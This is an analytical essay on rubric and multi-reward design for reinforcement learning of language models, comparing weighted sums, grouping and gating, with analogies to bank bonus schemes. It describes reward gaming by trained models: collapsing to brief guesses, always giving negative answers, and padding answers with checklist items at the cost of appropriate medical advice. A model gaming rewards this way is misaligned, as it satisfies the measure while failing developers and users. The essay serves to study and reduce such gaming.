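Suppose an agent has one unit of effort to divide among accuracy, coverage and concision, and the level of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The true weights are 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for concision, and λ is 0.5. The agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

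If the developer rewards only accuracy, with a weight of 1, the effective weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The developer, who never measures concision, might then add a reward for coverage, either at its true weight of 0.5 or at a weight of 2.

| Reward | Effort on accuracy | Effort on coverage | Effort on concision | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible division | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 1.500 |
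| Accuracy at 1 | 0.762 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 1.418 |
| Accuracy at 1, coverage at 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.429 |
| Accuracy at 1, coverage at 2 | 0.356 | 0.556 | 0.089 | 1.267 |

Adding coverage at its true weight raises the true value slightly, from 1.418 to 1.429, although it also takes effort away from concision. Adding it at a weight of 2 does net harm and produces reward gaming in the strict sense. As the agent shifts its effort to coverage, its reward under the new formula rises from 1.31 to 2.09, while the true value falls from 1.418 to 1.267.

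The best weight for coverage in this example is one third. That is a little less than coverage is really worth, because concision is unmeasured. Any weight above about 0.70 makes the outcome worse than leaving coverage out. Weakening the existing reward works better than adding a measure. If the developer rewards accuracy alone but halves its weight to 0.5, the value rises to 1.470, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument.

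Wang and Huang recommend that developers compute the ratio of effective to true weight for each quality before deployment, to predict where a model will put too much or too little effort. They state that a measured quality receives too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight, but the last case is a counterexample. Accuracy has half its true weight in the reward but receives 0.643 of the effort, above the ideal 0.444, because the other two qualities have no reward. A quality's ratio is therefore informative only when compared with the ratios of the other qualities.

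### Agents with many tools

According to Wang and Huang, the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and each interacting pair adds another, such as whether the agent passes one tool's output properly to the next. If all pairs interact, 10 tools involve at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation that checks two qualities per tool would cover 36% of them with 10 tools and 4% with 100. To keep up, evaluation costs would have to grow with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

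The falling share follows from the axiom, though the axiom counts every interaction as a separate quality regardless of how much it matters. The paper then concludes, without proof, that gaming grows as coverage shrinks. The main theorem establishes that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete, but not that less coverage means more distortion. The worked example contradicts that idea, because adding coverage at a weight of 2 leaves fewer qualities unmeasured and yet lowers the value.

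The model can also give the opposite result. Suppose all qualities have the same true weight, the measured ones have that weight in the reward, and λ and the square-root rule are as before. The agent with 10 tools then achieves 94.3% of the best possible value, and the agent with 100 tools achieves 98.3%. Wang and Huang propose giving the same AI model different numbers of tools and checking whether the qualities outside the evaluation get worse. This would be a useful test, but they have not run it.

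### What the fixed budget leaves out

This odd result arises because, in the model, an agent without rewards already divides its fixed total effort perfectly, so rewards can only make that division worse. In the three-quality example, removing all the rewards halves every effective weight but keeps their proportions correct, so the agent reaches the best possible value of 1.500. A language model, by contrast, has faults before rubric training, and a reward may correct some of them.

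The results change if the agent can increase its total effort, with each unit subtracting ½ from the value of the result. The best possible net value is then 1.125. With no rewards, the agent achieves 0.84. Rewarding accuracy raises this to 0.97, and adding coverage at its true weight raises it to 1.00. Effort on concision stays at 0.25 throughout, because the other qualities no longer compete with it. Giving coverage too much weight still does harm, though. At a weight of 2, the net value drops to 0.72 because the agent puts far more effort into coverage than it is worth.

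Some of a language model's resources are fixed and others are not. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans and found that the plans became much longer during early training runs. The researchers then set a strict length limit on the finished plan but let the model reason for as long as necessary. With this limit, adding content to the plan can mean cutting other content, but it doesn't reduce the time available for reasoning. Without a length limit, the model can address a new criterion without cutting anything, but the added text can still make the answer less concise.

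More resources don't necessarily improve the balance between qualities. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, model a developer who steers language models with rewards and sets their computing budget. In their model, a larger budget scales up the output but doesn't change which mixes of qualities a reward can produce.

Skalse and colleagues' pessimistic theorem, which shows that useful rewards are hackable, doesn't assume a limited budget of effort, but it does require a sufficiently rich range of possible policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results, including a more hopeful one. If there are only finitely many policies, then under a mild condition every true reward has an unhackable stand-in that still distinguishes between policies and isn't just the same reward in another form. The theorem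 guarantees that this stand-in exists, but a developer would still have to find it.

In rubric-based training, GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps the overall size of a group's advantages fixed, so a new criterion can gain influence over the update only by reducing that of the existing criteria. It takes no influence from unmeasured qualities, because they have none. An unmeasured quality declines if high-reward responses tend to be worse on it than the other responses in their group, and improves if they tend to be better. The effect on an unmeasured quality therefore depends on whether it competes with the measured ones.

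### Whether qualities compete

Economists call two tasks substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Wang and Huang allow for qualities that improve together. Careful reasoning, for instance, can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy would also improve coherence. They argue that such overlap reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it unless every unmeasured quality rises and falls exactly with something the evaluation measures.

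Accuracy and coverage can compete. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained language models to write long answers, using different rewards. When the reward measured only grounding, meaning whether evidence supports the statements in an answer, grounding improved quickly, but coverage of what the prompt required stayed at or below the untrained model's level. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, answers became much shorter within a few steps, because saying less is the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences. When the reward measured only coverage, grounding collapsed.

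The versions that combined a grounding reward with a second reward avoided both extremes. Their grounding rose more slowly, and their coverage stayed closer to the original model's. Here a second measure protected a quality that the first one damages, as Feltham and Xie's account of congruity predicts. The result also fits the multi-task view, since each reward on its own made the other quality worse or left it no better. The two qualities competed because each extra sentence could add coverage but also introduce an error. Effort was hardly the scarce resource, since a short answer takes less of it.

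*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared six versions of a model, sampling 50 answers to each question. Reasoning and tool use each improved the base model when trained alone, but training them together mostly produced a negative interaction. The interference occurred mainly on questions that either ability could solve by itself.

Other studies looked at training updates. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that the updates for mathematics and for question answering were almost unrelated across the whole model, but conflicted in some components and reinforced each other in others. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that conflict between tasks grows more slowly under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers. The researchers attribute this to advantages that shrink as the model improves, which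 makes the updates smaller. Because these studies concern separate tasks rather than qualities of a single answer, they show only that the strength of competition varies with the abilities involved and the training method.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about rubrics in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had GPT-5.6-Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions, then edit each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a rubric written by another language model. If good qualities tended to occur together, the edited answers should also have scored better on rubrics written by experts. Their scores didn't improve at all when the edits followed rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B, and improved only slightly with rubrics by Opus-5. Editing answers to fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect, substantially lowering their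 scores on the experts' rubrics.

The instruction to change as little as possible probably limited any side benefits, and training might produce more of them by making a model better at medicine in general. But a policy can also raise its rubric reward by inserting whatever each criterion mentions, which is close to what these edits did. These gains carry over poorly to requirements outside the rubric, so a developer who wants a particular quality can't count on getting it by rewarding others.

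## The view that the combining rule matters more than the number of measures

In the multi-task account, a quality suffers because the reward leaves it out or because something easier to measure competes with it. A third view is that a quality can suffer even when the reward includes it. A rubric can list the most important requirement, and the training judge can mark it correctly, but the policy can still learn to neglect it because the formula gives as many points for something easier. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about medical rubrics with dozens of criteria. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes it about small sets of separate rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

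### Easy points and hard ones

Under additive scoring, a reminder to drink can add as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and a small model can learn to add the reminder much sooner than it learns to make the decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents this as an argument about what the reward favours and does not claim to prove what a model will learn in training.

One alternative is to put related criteria into a group and give credit only to answers that meet all of them. Improving on one criterion then raises the reward only if the answer also meets the rest of its group. Suppose a group of three criteria accounts for 30% of the reward, and the policy meets each criterion independently. If it meets each of the other two 90% of the time, going from never to always meeting the third adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 to the expected reward. If it meets one of the other two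 only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.027. In a weighted sum with equal weights, it would add 0.1 in both cases.

Another alternative is gating, which gives credit for some criteria only if the answer meets another one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or meets two of them only partly. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, sorts criteria into dimensions and gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks any non-negotiable criterion in it. A judge can also read the whole checklist and give one overall score without a formula.

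These rules rank the three answers about the feverish baby differently. Answer A was the only one to give the urgent warning, but it left out home care. B and C covered home care, but C also recommended aspirin. The grouped version below puts the warning and the question about age and temperature in one group, with a weight of 6, and the three criteria on home care, including the one on aspirin, in another, with a weight of 7.

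| Combining rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, gated on the urgent warning | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| All five criteria at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gate ranks A first. Grouping ranks B slightly ahead, because success in one group can make up for failure in the other and the home-care group carries more weight. Requiring everything at once gives all three answers the same score, and GRPO gets no training signal from a set of responses with identical rewards.

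### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical prompts whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria, then evaluated it on HealthBench with two scores. Rubric coverage, which published work usually reports, is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the held-out physicians' criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, graded both. It scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

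Training with a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. In a repeat of the training with tests every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The size of the drop depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, but from 33.7 to 14.4 when scored by GPT-5.6-luna, which is from a third family.

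Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways, including inserting a needless test, to see what different rules would reward. One rule grouped the original criteria without changing their wording. Another was their own method, ProRubric, in which a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, such as one that fails an answer for delaying urgent care.

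| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would score higher than the original. Grouping removes the reward for naming items, but deleting the key advice still lowers the score by less than a point, about as much as a paraphrase changes it. Grouping therefore seems to help mainly by making easy points worth less.

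### Changing the rule and keeping the criteria

The researchers then trained the same model with different rewards. Each row of the table is an average of three runs, except the row for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
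| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus one criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

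Grouping the criteria without rewording them is the clearest test of the combining rule. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the worst of its three runs scored 31.9, compared with 28.4 for the best weighted-sum run. ProRubric's result is harder to interpret because the method also rewrites the criteria, and its failure clauses add requirements that weren't in the original rubric. Removing most of those clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

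Strict grouping isn't essential, though. A single holistic score from 1 to 10, based on the original checklist but with no grouping, did as well as ProRubric. Giving each ProRubric group a mark from 0 to 3, instead of all or nothing, made little difference. None of these versions scores every criterion separately and adds up the results. Merging everything into a single group gave the same appropriateness but lower coverage, probably because in about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared, every response got the same reward.

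Two other changes did not fix the weighted sum's problem. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so excess length cannot be the whole explanation, although the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Changing the weights also failed. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, this raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from about 14% to 38%, so other criteria still offered most of the points. A criterion's weight may also be a poor guide to its influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains, even when the judge correctly tells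 met criteria from unmet ones.

A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning. With the strongest penalty, the model trained on the weighted sum scored 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage.

Every version of reinforcement learning left the model below its untrained score of 54.1. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the untrained model scores well partly because it gives cautious answers that leave most of the detailed requirements unmet. ProRubric also keeps some of the original problem. Because it adds up the scores of its groups, a policy can still get a higher score by writing more, and its answers grew to three times their original length.

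The weights of those groups are another weakness. ProRubric sets each group's weight by adding up the weights of its criteria, so the total reflects how many criteria someone happened to write about a topic as well as how important the topic is. For a training prompt from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group on possible causes received 118 of the 233 points, while the group on recognising an emergency received 59. An answer that failed to send this person for urgent care could therefore earn about 75% of the reward.

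Reinforcement learning also did worse here than a simpler method, fine-tuning the untrained model on example answers released with the training data, each the best of six by rubric score. Fine-tuning raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to 35.1, so the prompts and rubrics were not harmful in themselves. However, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the science test GPQA by 12 points.

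### One more criterion

The results don't support the strongest form of this view, that only the combining rule matters. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. They still combined the scores with a weighted sum, but appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping. Coverage also rose slightly.

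This criterion was unusual because it asked for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, which is why the researchers don't count it as part of their method. It also had an unusually large weight. They set its weight to the rubric's total weight divided by the number of ProRubric groups, which made it between about a sixth and a third of the new total. A thirty-first item of ordinary weight might have had much less effect.

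The criterion worked mainly by discouraging length. The training judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, and in 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric. Deleting an answer's key sentence raised the failure rate only to 57%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the failures among the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unwarranted. Even so, the criterion complemented the better combining rules, raising appropriateness to 43.1 with ProRubric and to 44.1 with a holistic score.

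### Differences between subjects

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. They compared the subjects using four general criteria. A good answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only material that helps, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Criteria per prompt | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
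|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 27–32 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 7.5 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 27–32 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 27–32 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The number of criteria doesn't explain this pattern, since rubrics of similar length went with both the largest loss and a large gain. The researchers point instead to what the criteria reward. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it earned 32% as much as adding real content. In dialogue it earned 13% as much, and in writing and science it had no detectable effect. Science criteria often require a specific derivation, and a policy can't meet them by only mentioning it.

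Science answers got worse for another reason. Rubrics in all four subjects rewarded correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for, which made answers less focused. But writing answers still improved, even though their rubrics rewarded this material almost as strongly as the medical ones did. The researchers do not explain that result. They note that the subjects differ in both tasks and rubrics, so four subjects are too few to separate the effects of the two.

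The case for the combining rule is weaker in science, where grouping the original criteria, scoring them holistically and rewriting them one at a time each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Better results there apparently required both new wording and a new rule.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

Li and colleagues studied the problem in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the main requirement. This removes most of the uncertainty about the judge, which makes it easier to trace any damage to the combining rule.

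In their theoretical model, a policy either does nothing useful, pursues an easy reward or pursues a hard one. Suppose the easy reward is for a short answer and the hard one is for a correct answer. A quick guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. A reasoned answer is correct 91% of the time and both correct and short 10% of the time. The expected rewards under four combining rules are as follows.

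| Combining rule | Quick guess | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rewards | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.19 | 0.829 |
| Reward only if correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gated: 0.5 if correct, 1 if also short | 0.10 | 0.505 |

The plain average favours guessing, even though one of the rewards measures correctness perfectly. A guess and a reasoned answer are equally likely to earn both rewards. Otherwise, the guess always earns one, while the reasoned answer sometimes earns neither.

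Li and colleagues prove that this outcome holds in their model for any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives more for earning one than for earning none, and never gives less for earning both. Under such a rule, GRPO's average updates eventually make the policy choose the easy behaviour every time, wherever it starts. The result requires that the hard behaviour sometimes fails and that the two rewards are not always earned together.

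Whether this counts as reward gaming depends on what the developer values. If correctness has a true value of w₁ and brevity a smaller true value of w₂, guessing is worse than reasoning only if ρw₁ > w₂, where ρ is the chance that a reasoned answer is correct in the cases where it isn't both correct and short (0.9 in the example). A developer who valued brevity almost as much as correctness would be better off with the guesses.

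A second theorem covers gating, where brevity counts only for correct answers. With gating, the average updates lead to the reasoned behaviour from any starting point, however large the bonus for brevity, as long as reasoning sometimes succeeds. Both theorems apply to a policy with three possible behaviours and leave out the randomness of sampling. Neither covers how quickly the behaviour changes, which took more than a million updates in some of the calculations.

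### Tests on mathematics and programming

The experiments used difficult mathematics problems and models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The second reward was for answers under 200 tokens in one version and for a negative final answer in the other. The negative-answer reward was a deliberately bad measure, because only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The scores below are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

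| Reward | Brevity, 4B | Brevity, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Both required | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 0.453 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

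When the larger model trained on the average of correctness and brevity, its answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough for an answer template and a guessed number. Compared with training on correctness alone, training with the gate produced answers that were 44% shorter, averaging 175 tokens, and pass@4 was about five points lower. The untrained model probably scored low because its answers averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit must have cut many of them off.

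Programming gave similar results. When Li and colleagues rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model for programs that were correct and fast, averaging the rewards lowered pass@4 to 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness alone. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595, and the programs ran about 11% faster than those of the model trained on correctness alone.

Adding a bad third reward lowered accuracy when the rewards were summed, but the gate prevented this. The larger model's accuracy on a single attempt was 0.207 when it trained on the sum of correctness and brevity, and 0.018 when the sum also included negative answers. With the gate, its accuracy was 0.438 for two rewards and 0.452 for three.

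The collapse did not happen in every case. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the plain average of correctness and brevity, the model learned to reason briefly rather than guess. The gate also reduced accuracy more there, from 0.766 to 0.627. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaging correctness and brevity left accuracy at 0.579, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone and 0.663 with the gate. When the second reward was for negative answers, the same model performed about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044, which a short test would have missed.

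### Why smaller weights and stricter rules failed

In the experiments, a weight of 0.9 on correctness was enough to discourage guessing in only one case of four, although a calculation of expected rewards suggests it should be enough. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem, none correct and two of them short. Each short answer earns a reward equal to the weight on brevity, and the others earn zero. After the division, each short answer has an advantage of about +1.7, whether that weight is 0.5 or 0.001.

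In their calculations, the safe weight depends heavily on difficulty. When no answer can earn both rewards and the policy starts out mostly pursuing correctness, the second, easier reward can safely have up to 88% of the weight of correctness if attempts at correctness succeed 70% of the time. At a 30% success rate, the limit is 21%. If the policy instead starts out mostly pursuing the easier reward, with the same 30% success rate for correctness, even a thousandth of the weight of correctness is too much. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a single weight is unlikely to be safe for all of them.

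A sweep of weights on the smaller model supported this. Li and colleagues gave the reward for negative answers weights from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when only correctness was rewarded. The gate was much less sensitive to the size of its bonus. In the brevity experiment, accuracy stayed between 0.25 and 0.28 as the bonus varied sixteenfold.

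Giving reward only when an answer met both criteria did worse than rewarding correctness alone in all four cases. This rule gives no credit for an answer that is correct but long, so in the example above a reasoned answer is worth no more than a guess. When the second reward was for negative answers, the policy could earn reward only on the few problems whose correct answer was negative. The same kind of all-or-nothing grouping helped with medical rubrics, so its failure here suggests that grouping works only if the criteria in a group belong together and the policy can often meet all of them.

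### Choosing what to gate on

A gate needs one measure that takes priority over the others. Li and colleagues propose a way to identify it automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how unlikely the copy's text would have been under the original model. The reward that changes the model least becomes the gate. They reason that the original model would almost never write shortcuts, such as always giving the same negative number. In every mathematics and programming setting where they ran this test, correctness changed the model least, and the competing reward changed it 2.8 to 23 times as much.

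The experiments didn't test a reward that the untrained model already earns on nearly every attempt, such as one for politeness. Such a reward would hardly change the model, so the method could favor it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a sound measure, and that their method assumes at least one reward has no such shortcut. The method also takes a separate training run for each reward, which is practical for three fixed rewards but not for rubrics whose criteria differ across thousands of prompts.

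In those rubrics, someone has to label the essential criteria, and a language model has to judge whether each answer meets them. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested how well gates work under these conditions. They had a model mark two kinds of links between criteria. In a prerequisite link, an answer should get full credit on one criterion only if it meets another. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. In an activation link, a criterion applies only in certain circumstances. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical caveat applies only if the answer gives clinical advice.

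Their method discounts a criterion's score when the one it depends on is doubtful:

adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q)·λ)

Here q is the adjusted score of the other criterion, between 0 and 1, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that criterion fails completely. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for activation links. If the judge scores the use of evidence at 0.9 but the facts at 0.1, a strong link reduces the 0.9 to about 0.25. A criterion with several links has one such factor for each link.

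Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics for medicine, writing and law. The average score on three benchmarks was 66.4 with a weighted sum, 72.6 with the discounts, and 64.0 with strict gates on the same links between criteria. The three methods ranked in the same order with Llama-3.1-8B. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict gates remove valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. The medical rubrics averaged about eleven links each, so one wrong verdict could cancel points for several other criteria. Li and colleagues' strict gate didn't have this problem because it relied on an answer check or program tests.

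Rewording the criteria produced about half of the improvement. When Lv and colleagues wrote the conditions into the criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average for Qwen2.5-7B rose to 69.9. Choosing the right links also mattered, since random links did slightly worse than none on the medical benchmark. But all three benchmarks grade answers with rubrics, so these scores don't show whether the discounts would prevent a loss like the one in appropriateness. The method also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

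Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a softer gate for an agent that answers questions by searching. The original reward added scores for correctness and for basing the answer on retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for frequent searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied every term except correctness by a factor that rises with correctness, from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a fully correct one, and reports that this stopped the gaming.

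The other measures were still useful. Training on correctness alone collapsed after about 600 steps, with the agent searching excessively. These results come from the runs of one practitioner, Verma, who had not finished testing what each measure contributed. The gate switches off penalties as well as rewards, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer gets no extra penalty for needless searching.

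Verma's gate is also limited on hard tasks, because if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the policy can't learn from the other measures. Verma recommends starting with supervised training on examples, partial credit for correctness or easier tasks until the policy succeeds often enough for the gate to open.

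## How organisations weighted and gamed many measures

Long before developers trained models on rubrics, employers had to choose whether to combine performance measures by formula or by a supervisor's judgement. Meyer notes in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* that across firms, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. This is a reason to use several measures, because measures that always rose and fell together would all contain the same information. But to decide which of two people deserves the larger bonus, an employer has to get a single ranking from measures that disagree. Meyer argues that people will game a formula, but that if a supervisor weighs the measures case by case, they won't understand how their results affect their pay.

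A weighted sum of rubric criteria is a formula of this kind. A training judge that reads the whole checklist and gives one overall mark works more like the supervisor. One large bank tried both a formula and supervisors' judgement within a few years.

### A bonus formula that staff learned to game

Meyer calls the bank Global Financial Services, or GFS, in a separate chapter on performance measurement. From 1993 to 1996, its western region based staff pay on both financial and non-financial measures. The first plan used a formula with explicit weights, which was meant to put the two kinds of measure on an equal footing. Meyer reports that staff learned to earn substantial bonuses without improving the bank's financial results.

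This looks like the compensation problem in medical rubrics. The bank wanted good service as well as profit, but its formula let staff earn points on some measures while failing on others. Financial results didn't improve, so the points must have come largely from the non-financial measures. Meyer doesn't say which ones staff exploited, and he doesn't compare the plan with one based on profit alone. The case therefore shows that people will game added measures, but not that adding them increased gaming overall.

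Management responded with a form of gating, making bonuses depend on reaching certain financial and customer-satisfaction targets, which Meyer calls hurdles. Meyer says the hurdles complicated the formula and made it very hard to explain to staff. GFS then gave up fixed weights and let supervisors combine the measures by judgement. Meyer doesn't report whether the hurdles reduced gaming.

In an interview that Meyer quotes, Kaplan recommended that firms use the balanced scorecard's measures for several months, or even a year, before linking them to bonuses, so they can be confident in both the measures and the data. Meyer thinks this understates the problem, because even good measures conflict, and in a competitive market a measure that was right can become useless or harmful overnight.

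Other firms were dissatisfied too. Surveys by the Institute of Management Accountants found that the share of companies using non-financial measures rose from 50% in 1992 to 66% in 1996. Over the same period, the share of respondents who thought their measures supported management's objectives poorly or less than adequately rose from 35% to 43%. That share was back down to 33% by 2001, with no clear trend in between. The first survey covered 350 large companies and the 1996 survey about 1,300 companies of all sizes, so the comparison is rough. The surveys also measured accountants' satisfaction, which is only loosely related to gaming.

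### How supervisors weighed the measures

Budde notes in his work on congruity that a contract can leave the weights to the principal's discretion. *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) examined how this worked at GFS. The scorecard for branch managers included financial, customer and strategy measures but had no formula for combining them. The researchers compared the measures with supervisors' ratings to work out each measure's effective weight, which is how much it actually influenced the rating.

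They tested predictions from two fields. Economic theory suggests giving more weight to measures that contain more information about what the firm wants. Psychology suggests supervisors will rely on measures that are easy to interpret and compare. The accounting professor James Martin summarises the results as follows.

| Measures expected to get more weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-financial measures that better predict financial results | Not supported |
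| Objective measures, compared with subjective ones | Supported for financial and customer measures, but not for strategy |
| Results, compared with the activities that produce them | Supported for financial measures, but not for strategy |
| External measures, compared with internal ones | Supported for financial and customer measures, but not for strategy |
| Measures based on several indicators, compared with single items | Supported for financial and customer measures, but not for strategy |
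| Measures with targets, compared with those without | Supported |
| Financial or non-financial measures (no clear prediction) | Financial measures got more weight |

The first row matters most to the case for using many measures. A bank might track customer satisfaction because satisfied customers should bring in more money later. Ittner and Larcker (2000) argued in a newspaper article that measures such as quality may forecast a company's performance better than its financial data, although they are harder to implement. At GFS, supervisors ignored some measures that predicted later financial results and gave weight to others that did not.

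Supervisors gave financial measures most of the weight, although the scorecard was supposed to balance them with the other measures. According to Meyer, this happened gradually, and little of the balance remained after several quarters of subjective weighting. Supervisors also considered factors that were not on the scorecard and changed their criteria from quarter to quarter.

Branch managers complained of favouritism and said they didn't know which criteria determined their bonuses. The process also took a great deal of time, because supervisors had to combine many measures into each rating without a rule. GFS eventually replaced the plan with a formula based only on revenue. The complaints concerned how supervisors used the scorecard, and a revenue formula was at least predictable, so the change doesn't show that a single measure worked better.

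Staff had gamed the original formula by collecting points that were too easy to earn. Under subjective weighting, many measures had so little influence that staff had hardly any reason to game them, but this also meant the measures gave little protection against the pursuit of short-term profit.

Supervisors elsewhere have also moved weight back to a familiar financial measure. *How Adopting New Performance Measures Affects Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Du and colleagues, 2018) studied Chinese state-owned enterprises that began to use economic value added, which is profit minus a charge for the capital a business uses. When an enterprise did badly on this new measure but well on the older one, return on equity, supervisors shifted weight back to return on equity instead of penalising the enterprise. The researchers attribute this to concerns about fairness, which gave supervisors room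 to follow their personal preferences.

### A gate at Citibank

*Citibank* (Simons and Davila, 1997), a Harvard Business School teaching case, describes a scorecard the bank used for its California branches in 1996. The scorecard covered financial results, strategy, customer satisfaction, control, people and standards. A supervisor rated each component below par, par or above par, then gave an overall rating on the same scale. The bonus was 0, 15% or 30% of salary, depending on the overall rating.

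This may be the same plan that Ittner, Larcker and Meyer studied. Both accounts concern branches of a large retail bank in the western United States in the same period, so they may not be independent evidence.

In the case, James McGaran managed a bank branch in the financial district of Los Angeles. His profits were about 19% above plan, but his customer-satisfaction scores were poor. The bank appears to have used an early form of gating, in which a manager rated below par on any component couldn't be rated above par overall, so excellent profits couldn't make up for unhappy customers.

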